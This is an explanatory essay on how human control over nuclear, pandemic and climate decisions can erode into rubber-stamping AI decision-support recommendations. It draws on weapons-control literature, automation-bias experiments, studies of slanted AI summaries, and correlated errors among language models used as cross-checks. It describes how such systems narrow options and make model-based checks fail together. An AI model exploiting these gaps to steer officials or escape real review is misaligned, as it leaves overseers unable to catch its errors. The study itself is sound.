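# How Human Control over Nuclear, Pandemic and Climate Decisions Could Erode into Formal Approval of Machine Recommendations

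## What meaningful human control is, and how it can become a formality

Governments reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, close a country's borders against a new disease, or cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The officials who prepare and make these decisions can now use decision-support systems, software that filters evidence, assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the final step to a person. That person may keep the legal authority to decide but come to do little more than sign off on the system's recommendation.

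Meaningful human control means that a person can understand, judge and refuse a decision, and that others can hold that person responsible for it. At the other extreme is formal ratification, in which a person with the authority to decide approves machine recommendations without exercising any judgement that could have changed the outcome. The risk is that control gradually becomes ratification without anyone choosing this.

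In an invented case, a health ministry runs software that combines hospital admissions, sewage samples and airline bookings. The software recommends closing a region's airports for fourteen days because of a new respiratory virus. The minister, who alone can order the closure, asks the epidemiologists on duty what data the recommendation is based on. They find that two of the five sewage stations sent the same file twice. The minister has them rerun the estimate without the duplicates, phones a hospital in the region, and learns that its intensive care ward is filling up. After an hour and a half, she approves the closure.

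In a second version of the same morning, the recommendation arrives between two meetings, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The minister cannot see the sewage data and does not know what the score measures. She remembers that a colleague who delayed the previous recommendation had to explain himself to a parliamentary committee. She approves within a minute. The airports close, and the ministry's log shows the same entry as in the first version, with the recommendation, her name and the word "approved". If the duplicate files had produced a false alarm, she would have found out through the calls she made in the first version, but in this one she would have closed the airports unnecessarily.

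### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human involvement does not distinguish between these two mornings. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, where it described control systems that included a person. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied it to weapons in the form most people now use. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it, and with the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

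*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision. The process cannot produce a decision without the contribution of a person in the loop. With a person on the loop, it produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. An influential scale of automation levels presents this difference as just another small step. At its fifth level the computer acts if the human approves, and at its sixth it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a short time. A human who does nothing therefore blocks the action at the fifth level but allows it at the sixth.

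By this definition both ministers were in the loop, because the airports could not close without a signature. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it is, even though a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them provides no oversight. A well-prepared person on the loop can offer better protection.

Weapons provide real cases of the same problem. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous", because the supervision was so limited that the person might as well have been absent. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes the army's C-RAM system, which detects, tracks and fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but a former operator described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to do the rest. DiNapoli also points out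 that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on how one defines the process. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. In US nuclear policy, for example, a 2024 White House framework forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the phrase itself sets no minimum for what that human must do.

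### Where the term comes from

The word "meaningful" entered the weapons debate to fill this gap. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, replied to both. It observed that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which would require adequate information, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

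The information requirement covers the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and why "any specific object has been suggested as a target". So the campaigners already had in mind a machine that recommends targets. In November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) described to diplomats a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else, an example that later writers kept repeating. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) said that, at a minimum, control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

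Diplomats nevertheless spent most of the following decade discussing weapons that fire without human approval. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) brings the idea back to machines that only advise, with nuclear early warning as one of its two cases. It asks that decision-makers be able to check whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, form a considered view of its recommendation, and foresee the effects of acting on it. The human is meant to be a fail-safe who catches errors the software cannot detect in itself. Where working conditions prevent this, the paper says, a "procedural façade of control" remains.

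### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest philosophical account. It starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to help someone in the street but cannot go out fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second, because those reasons are someone else's. The paper treats the people and the machine together as one mechanism and applies both conditions to it.

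The first test, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts. Its form comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it covers how the system would respond if the facts were different. A system that passes would register children if they were at the target, and would not if there were none. Good past results are not enough. In one example, a classifier sorts photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

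The second test, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this test without bad faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are accountable for its use, while the commanders accept that they are accountable but overestimate what the machine can do.

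The tracing condition is easier to apply to the ministry. On the second morning, the developers may know that duplicate files can mislead the software, but assume that somebody checks for them. The minister knows whom the public will blame, but has never heard of duplicate files. Tracking is harder to judge because the account allows a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. Good software could therefore pass the test even if the final signature is only a formality. In that case, the ministry would have lost its chance to catch the software's mistakes.

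Under this account, a person can have meaningful control and still make a bad decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why a court can convict the commander.

### Four working conditions

Tracking and tracing are criteria for judging a whole arrangement of people and machines, but the definition of meaningful human control also implies more practical requirements for the individual official. To understand and judge a recommendation, the official needs a basis for judging it, enough time and the necessary skill. The official must also be free to refuse it. Responsibility depends on all of these, because it is unfair to blame people for an outcome they could neither assess nor prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that such blame is hard to enforce in court.

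| Condition | What the person needs | The minister who only signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Evidence that did not pass through the system making the recommendation | Could not see the sewage data |
| Enough time | Long enough to examine the evidence and consider alternatives | Had a minute between meetings |
| Competence | The skill to notice that a recommendation is wrong | Did not know what the score measured |
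| Real freedom to refuse | The power to change the outcome, at a bearable personal cost | Expected to face a committee |

Other writers give similar lists. DiNapoli compares definitions that four organisations published between 2014 and 2017. All four ask for some kind of information or awareness. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control also asks for time to deliberate, and the Center for a New American Security asks for proper training. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, name expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome, and calls approval without them "largely formal".

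Requiring information to be independent goes further than most of these lists do. Baum and Laux justify the requirement by asking whether a person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could. They find it harder to say this of a doctor who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care and has learned to see danger the way its models represent it. That doctor may still be reasoning with the system's categories when overruling it, so more data on the screen would not fully restore independence.

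Competence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the need for closer supervision, the staff's ability to switch it off, the risk of enemy tampering, and the operators' training. They doubt that commanders can do all this merely because procedures require it.

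Freedom to refuse is the disputed item. Three of the four definitions DiNapoli compares require that a human be able to intervene. DiNapoli thinks this is too strict, because many states already use defensive weapons that leave little room for intervention. The objection is reasonable for a weapon that is already active, but much weaker for advice, which a human can refuse before anything has happened.

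The conditions are necessary for control but do not guarantee it. A minister who has all four can still sign a recommendation without reading it. People also follow a machine's wrong advice even when contrary evidence is available, a tendency known as automation bias.

### The erosion argument

The argument that control will decay into ratification runs as follows.

1. Decision-support systems become useful. On ordinary cases their recommendations are as good as the officials' own judgement or better, and they arrive faster.
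2. Reliance on them grows, because following them usually works and checking them usually turns up nothing.
3. As reliance grows, the four conditions weaken. Offices drop their separate sources of information, shorten reviews, stop practising the unaided task, and begin to treat refusal as the choice that needs explaining.
4. Formal authority stays where it was. The law names the same official, and the log fills with that official's approvals.
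5. An unfamiliar case arises, one unlike those on which developers trained and tested the system, and the recommendation is wrong.
6. No other safeguard stops the action.

The error therefore passes unchecked, with the approval of the person whose task was to catch it.

The conclusion follows almost by definition, since ratification means that no judgement could have changed the outcome. The premises need evidence. Anyone can check the fourth by reading statutes and command rules. The other five have to be tested by observing institutions, and any of them could prove false in a given one. The argument depends most on the third, which is also the easiest to resist, because a ministry can adopt useful software without dismissing its epidemiologists or cutting reviews to a minute.

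Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean a widening gap between how far people rely on a system and how far independent evidence justifies that reliance. In their account, each satisfactory use raises reliance, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a schematic idea in a perspective article, not as a measurement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) supports the third premise by similarly claiming that oversight breaks down when institutions keep people in the process but make them work too fast, without the underlying data, and in a culture that rewards speed.

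Most of the evidence for these steps comes from military targeting, medicine, public administration and software work, where the same people handle similar cases every day. The gravest nuclear, pandemic and climate decisions are rare. A head of government may face such a decision once, so habits built by repetition should matter less there than among the watch officers and modellers below, who handle alerts and forecasts daily and whose work determines what reaches the top. Rarity also strengthens the premise about unfamiliar cases, because no developer has records of a nuclear war between two armed states to train on. Amoroso and colleagues add that even very high measured accuracy in launch detection would not rule out an occasional false alarm.

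### Delegation and justified reliance

Openly handing a task to a machine differs from letting control erode. Article 36's November 2013 paper discusses artillery shells with sensors, such as the SMArt 155. A commander chooses the area, and the shell strikes the first object there that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine, so it might strike a school bus. One can object to such a weapon, but the commander made a choice, and others can criticise the area and the time limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this kind of control, exercised in advance and at a distance. When control erodes, nobody makes such a choice, so nobody sets limits or asks whether the system is fit for its larger role.

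Justified reliance is harder to tell apart from erosion. People follow their doctors' advice without being able to check the reasoning, and the minister who only signed could say that the software is better at this than she is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest version of that defence, which is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion only lowers your accuracy, so the adviser's output should replace your reasons altogether. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites some evidence for this, a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was the better of the two, adding the human made the results worse.

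Lange still rejects full replacement, and holds that a user should defer strongly to a proven system by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. An official who checks for these exceptions and then defers has made a judgement that could have changed the outcome, so the approval is not a formality even if the official never refuses a recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a run of unchanged approvals can mean either a good model or a ceremonial review, so the log will not show whether the official made these checks.

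The first of Lange's exceptions matters most for catastrophic decisions. A minister can reasonably trust a forecast of hospital admissions if it has a long record of success. But a recommendation to close a country or to treat a radar signal as an attack has no comparable record, even when every component it relies on does.

### Is the concept too vague to apply?

Critics object that the word "meaningful" adds nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conceded in 2018 that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of the term and so could not derive rules from it. According to DiNapoli, states have still not agreed on a definition. In a passage that the Australian Army Research Centre quotes, Article 36 itself wrote that "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" human judgement refer to the same or similar concepts. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp,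 2022) tries to remove an ambiguity in the term, which had by then spread well beyond weapons. Tracking has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough.

A vague standard can also do harm. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They cite Ben Green's argument that such oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies escape accountability for them.

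The objection is right that the phrase alone cannot settle hard cases, but some cases are easy. A person who presses a button when a light comes on does not have meaningful control. DiNapoli, who wants the US Department of Defense to adopt the standard, proposes a deliberately simple minimum, that control is generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes. The four conditions add detail, and an inspector can put each to a particular office as a question: Can the minister reach the sewage data without going through the software? How much time does her diary leave for the decision? Could she or her staff tell a duplicate file from an outbreak? What happened to the last person who refused? The inspector can also plant a seeded error, a recommendation known to be wrong, and see whether anyone refuses it.

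How well an office must do on these tests remains a matter of judgement, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". If a decision comes once in a generation, the office can be tested only in exercises, where officials may well guess that nothing is at stake.

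## Machine-prepared evidence and options

The careful minister in the invented case spent an hour and a half checking the evidence for closing the region's airports, the only measure the software had proposed. She never asked why she was considering that measure. Testing passengers on arrival might have worked as well at a lower cost, but nobody had presented that option to her. A person with full authority and good judgement can still be choosing within limits that software set hours earlier.

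### From raw data to a default

The software begins by selecting data. At the ministry it reads only three sources, so the minister cannot see what others would have shown, such as school absences or calls to family doctors. Selection also continues while a system runs. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, describes a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed down its list and promoted feeds with more confident matches. After another sensor hinted at the departure, an analyst found the person only by rewinding the footage by hand, which was possible because the analyst still had access to the raw footage.

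A summary then condenses the selected material and loses the original's emphasis and often its doubts. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. On average, about a fifth of the summaries changed the source's tone, for example from neutral to negative, and about one in twenty relied too heavily on the source's opening. These figures are rough because the models were small or old and another model judged the tone. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers five model families and puts the rate of tone changes at 26 per cent. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models with human writers and found that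 the models' news summaries often showed more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission. The rates were higher still in summaries about science and public health.

An assessment turns the summary into a judgement with a number attached, such as the 94 per cent in the ministry's recommendation. The number does not show which rival explanations the system considered, so a system that ruled out duplicate sewage files could print the same figure as one that never considered them. Nor does it show how the developers defined what they were measuring. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that such systems replace need with a predicted cost and risk with a probability, and that this shapes a decision well before anyone makes it. If the ministry's developers defined risk as intensive care admissions over the next fourteen days, the score leaves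 out the patients who will miss an imported medicine because the airports are shut.

When the software also generates the options, the loss is hardest to notice, because nothing on the page shows that an option is missing. Ranking hides less, since the decision-maker may see every listed option, but not how narrowly the second lost to the first or which goal decided the order. The screen layout also makes one choice the default. Talbert gives the example of an interface that takes one click to approve a target and five to question it. The default is even stronger for a person on the loop, because the recommendation takes effect without a click.

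### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for workflows in which software determines which options reach a commander. The software filters out the competing hypotheses, and the commander can only approve or reject the one target left. Talbert distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

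Training people to be sceptical may help them weigh what they can see, but it does little to help them consider options they have never heard of. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

His essay describes a believable mechanism but gives no measured instance of it. He cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators reportedly spent little time on each proposed target, but he calls the case contested and says his argument does not depend on it. His other example is the Patriot missile crews who in 2003 trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. By his own account, those crews could see the alternatives, so their error was automation bias rather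 than the mechanism he describes.

A decision-maker given a single option can still refuse it, and a commander who examines the one target and is ready to reject it is not merely giving formal approval. But refusal is a good substitute for choice only when doing nothing is safe. A commander who doubts a planned strike can often wait. A minister facing an outbreak cannot, and if closing the airports is the only measure presented, she has no good way to act on her doubts about it. The same would hold for AI in the systems that inform nuclear decisions, where waiting may also look dangerous. Time also matters, because a head of government with a day to decide can ask the cabinet what else is possible, while a commander whose aircraft are short of fuel probably will not ask for alternatives.

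### How summaries and first answers shift judgement

The experiments on this question used shoppers, web users, trainee teachers and doctors. Their settings were very different from cabinet decision-making, but they test the same steps.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated health topics. Some saw an AI summary stressing benefits, some saw one stressing harms, and a control group saw none. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest shift. Support for policies moved by a similar amount after summaries about harms but did not detectably change after summaries about benefits. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support. Summaries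 of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. An epidemiologist reading about influenza should be fairly safe from this influence, but few people in a ministry know the topic well in the first days of a new virus.

Studies have found much larger effects where little is at stake. In the San Diego study of tone, 70 participants read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product 84 per cent of the time after reading a summary and 52 per cent after reading the original reviews, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 278 people, who often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking officials whether a briefing swayed them is a poor test.

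Suggestions influence people while they are still forming a view. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that offered slanted completions, and their attitudes moved towards its position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them did not prevent the shift.

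To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed writing sessions to 19 participants in interviews and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with a deliberately opinionated assistant. Its suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had finished thinking of their own ideas. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestions. Topics the assistant had raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could edit anything. A minister with a draft options paper is in much the same position, since she can strike out any line but someone else drew up the options.

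If early suggestions sway people's judgment, forming a view first should help. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers in China, assigned to three groups. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a planted mistake. In those cases, people who chose first were right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. They also did worse than the group without AI. When the recommendations were good, the order made no significant difference.

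Doctors did no worse when they saw the machine's answer first in a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy US physicians worked through difficult cases. They scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's answer first, 82 per cent when they saw it second and 75 per cent without it, and the gap between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better. But this AI scored close to 90 per cent unaided. Together with Yan's result, this suggests that the harm from seeing the machine's answer first depends on how often that answer is wrong, which nobody knows in an unfamiliar case.

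The best evidence against a strong effect comes from working hospitals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in China. A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote referral reports with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests, which the specialists read for about 15 seconds. If the reports had steered the specialists, their clinical notes should have differed from those on patients without a report. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment.

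So a machine-written brief does not always determine the decision. But these specialists then met the patient, which gave them information that had not passed through the chatbot. A minister cannot examine an epidemic in person. The closest she can come is to phone the hospital, and she can only do that if she knows whom to call.

### When the checks share their errors

Institutions usually guard against a bad brief by having someone else check it. Suppose 1,000 wrong recommendations go through two checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, 100 get past the first check and 10 of those get past the second. If both checks miss the same cases, all 100 get past both. Each check is equally accurate in both situations, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

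*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for the share that two checks both miss. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, that share is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For two checks that each miss 10 per cent, it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between the misses | Errors that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
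|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 100 |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured when pairs of language models judged whether statements were true, using one method of reading the models' internal states. Pairs from different developers' families had a correlation of 0.26, and pairs from the same family 0.36. Taking the second model from another company barely helped in their data. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that method and rose slightly with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which family it came from.

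*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the problem that year, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies, which means that better models may not make better cross-checks. These percentages differ from the correlation in the table because they count only cases where both models were wrong. They matter because, to a reviewer, the same wrong answer from two models looks like confirmation.

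Adding more models does not solve this, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ carries as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected for unanimous independent judges of the same quality.

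The average correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same problem 5.2 per cent of the time, about two and a half times the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. That estimate comes from only 17 problems, so the exact figure is uncertain.

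Forecasting is closer to what a crisis demands than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus users had absorbed these errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and forecast better than all three models, so they had little reason to copy them.

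In a ministry, an analyst may use a language model to sort the reports, an aide may use one to write the brief, and a reviewer may ask one whether the brief is sound. The minister sees three names on the file and reasonably assumes they represent three independent opinions, though the same model may have shaped all of them. Talbert lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He recommends that different people find the target and authorise the strike, but this separation protects less if both rely on the same model.

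A second check can also lose its independence if the checker has seen the first answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. But when the prompt included the physician's answers, the AI's list of diagnoses overlapped fully with the physician's in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when they were left out.

### Human staffs filter too

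Leaders have long relied on aides to select from the raw reports, and the aides' careers and loyalties affect what they choose. Talbert grants that the failure he describes is not new. Shared bias is not new either. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters already guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as the models. This suggests that the models learned those biases from people, although the comparison covers only five topics.

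Machines can also add options. Everett and colleagues had their AI offer five possible diagnoses where the exercise asked for three. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described using language models to find diagnoses they had not thought of, often after working out their own. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an experiment with 3,793 adults, found that AI advice can reduce common errors of judgement, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The effect depends on the type of error and how the advice is designed.

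Consulting several models can widen the range of options even when their answers are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. An office that asked several models for options and kept all their differing answers would very often have the right one on its list, but it would need a person able to recognise it.

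The reply is weakest on independence. Kohli estimated that small human panels were worth between four and six independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine models. Rival agencies also collect different data and have reasons to point out each other's mistakes. If they all adopt similar software, a minister who consults a second agency may get an assessment with the same omissions as the first.

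Researchers could settle much of this by giving officials in an exercise the same crisis, with briefs prepared by a human staff, a decision-support system, or both. They would plant in the raw files one sound option and one fact that contradicts the obvious reading of the crisis. They would then count how often each item reached the brief, and how often officials asked for it when it did not. If machine-written briefs kept the planted items at least as often as human ones, and different systems dropped different things, there would be much less reason to worry about filtering. If machine-written briefs listed more options but left out the same items in every office, officials would have a narrower choice than the longer lists suggested. The experiments above vary the slant, order or presence of machine advice, but none removes a good option and counts how many participants notice.

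## Deference to machine recommendations

Even when a brief contains every relevant fact and option, approval is only a formality if the reader follows the recommendation without weighing them. In the hypothetical case, the minister could not see the sewage data on the second morning, but she might have approved the closure just as quickly with the data on her screen.

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as the minister would if she closed the airports because of duplicate files. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as she would if the software showed nothing unusual during a real outbreak and she assumed all was well. Errors of omission are harder to trace afterwards because the log contains neither a recommendation nor an approval.

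People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have found both tendencies. If aversion is the stronger tendency when the stakes are high, the erosion argument is much weaker, because officials would keep refusing or changing the system's recommendations.

### An early cockpit experiment

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events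 and told them what to press. The researchers told this half that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

Each student faced 100 events. In six, the aid gave no prompt, and students using it missed 41 per cent of those events. Students without the aid, watching the same gauges, missed 3 per cent. In six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

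Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained more on the many events the aid got right than they lost on the few it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the three error rates but left out this gain. An institution that looks only at its average result would see the gain but miss the new errors.

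The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they guessed that it notified them of 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. So an official can know that a system makes mistakes, and even overestimate how many, but still rely on it to do the monitoring.

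Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display warned trained pilots of an engine fire that did not exist. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down the engine without other signs would be less safe. Officials' accounts of how they would check a machine's recommendation may predict their behavior just as poorly.

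Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some had orders to verify each one. None of this measurably reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. The result for pairs matters to any institution that relies on a second signature. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they couldn't watch the gauges all the time, but a minister's deputy usually has other work too.

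These tasks were quick and repetitive, so they resemble the work of a duty officer watching alerts more than that of a head of government making one grave decision.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Two American military accidents seem to show both tendencies at their worst. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the army's Patriot system with the navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire either with an operator's approval or automatically unless an operator stops them. The army set Patriot to fire automatically by default and trained its crews largely through rote drills. The navy had several sailors work on identifying each radar contact and warned in its training documents that parts of Aegis could fail.

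During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. These three cases made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of these cases the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and an operator with the authority to refuse confirmed it against a misidentified aircraft.

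The USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis computerized combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official inquiry found that the crew misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing and thought a fighter was descending towards them. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

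Writers therefore use Patriot as the example of too much trust and Vincennes as the example of too little. The Vincennes example is weaker than it looks, because the crew could have made their mistake without distrusting Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, reports a narrower finding from the official investigation: Aegis supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing. An engineer had argued angrily during development for an indicator of whether an aircraft was rising or falling, but the display had none, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on scratch pads.

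Ding also describes a possible mix-up over track numbers, the labels that the system attaches to radar contacts. Aegis may have given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier far away. A sailor who asked for an update under the old number would then have received correct figures for the American aircraft. If this happened, the fatal report that the airliner was descending came from a sailor who trusted the system.

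The Patriot case also had causes other than blind trust. Training exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe, and pilots were afraid to fly where Patriots were tracking. Reviewers for the Pentagon remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Ding blames a development process in which the manufacturer heard from operators only when the design was nearly finished. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide and little to go on except the system's own identification. Calling this automation bias is fair, but a more sceptical crew would still have lacked independent information.

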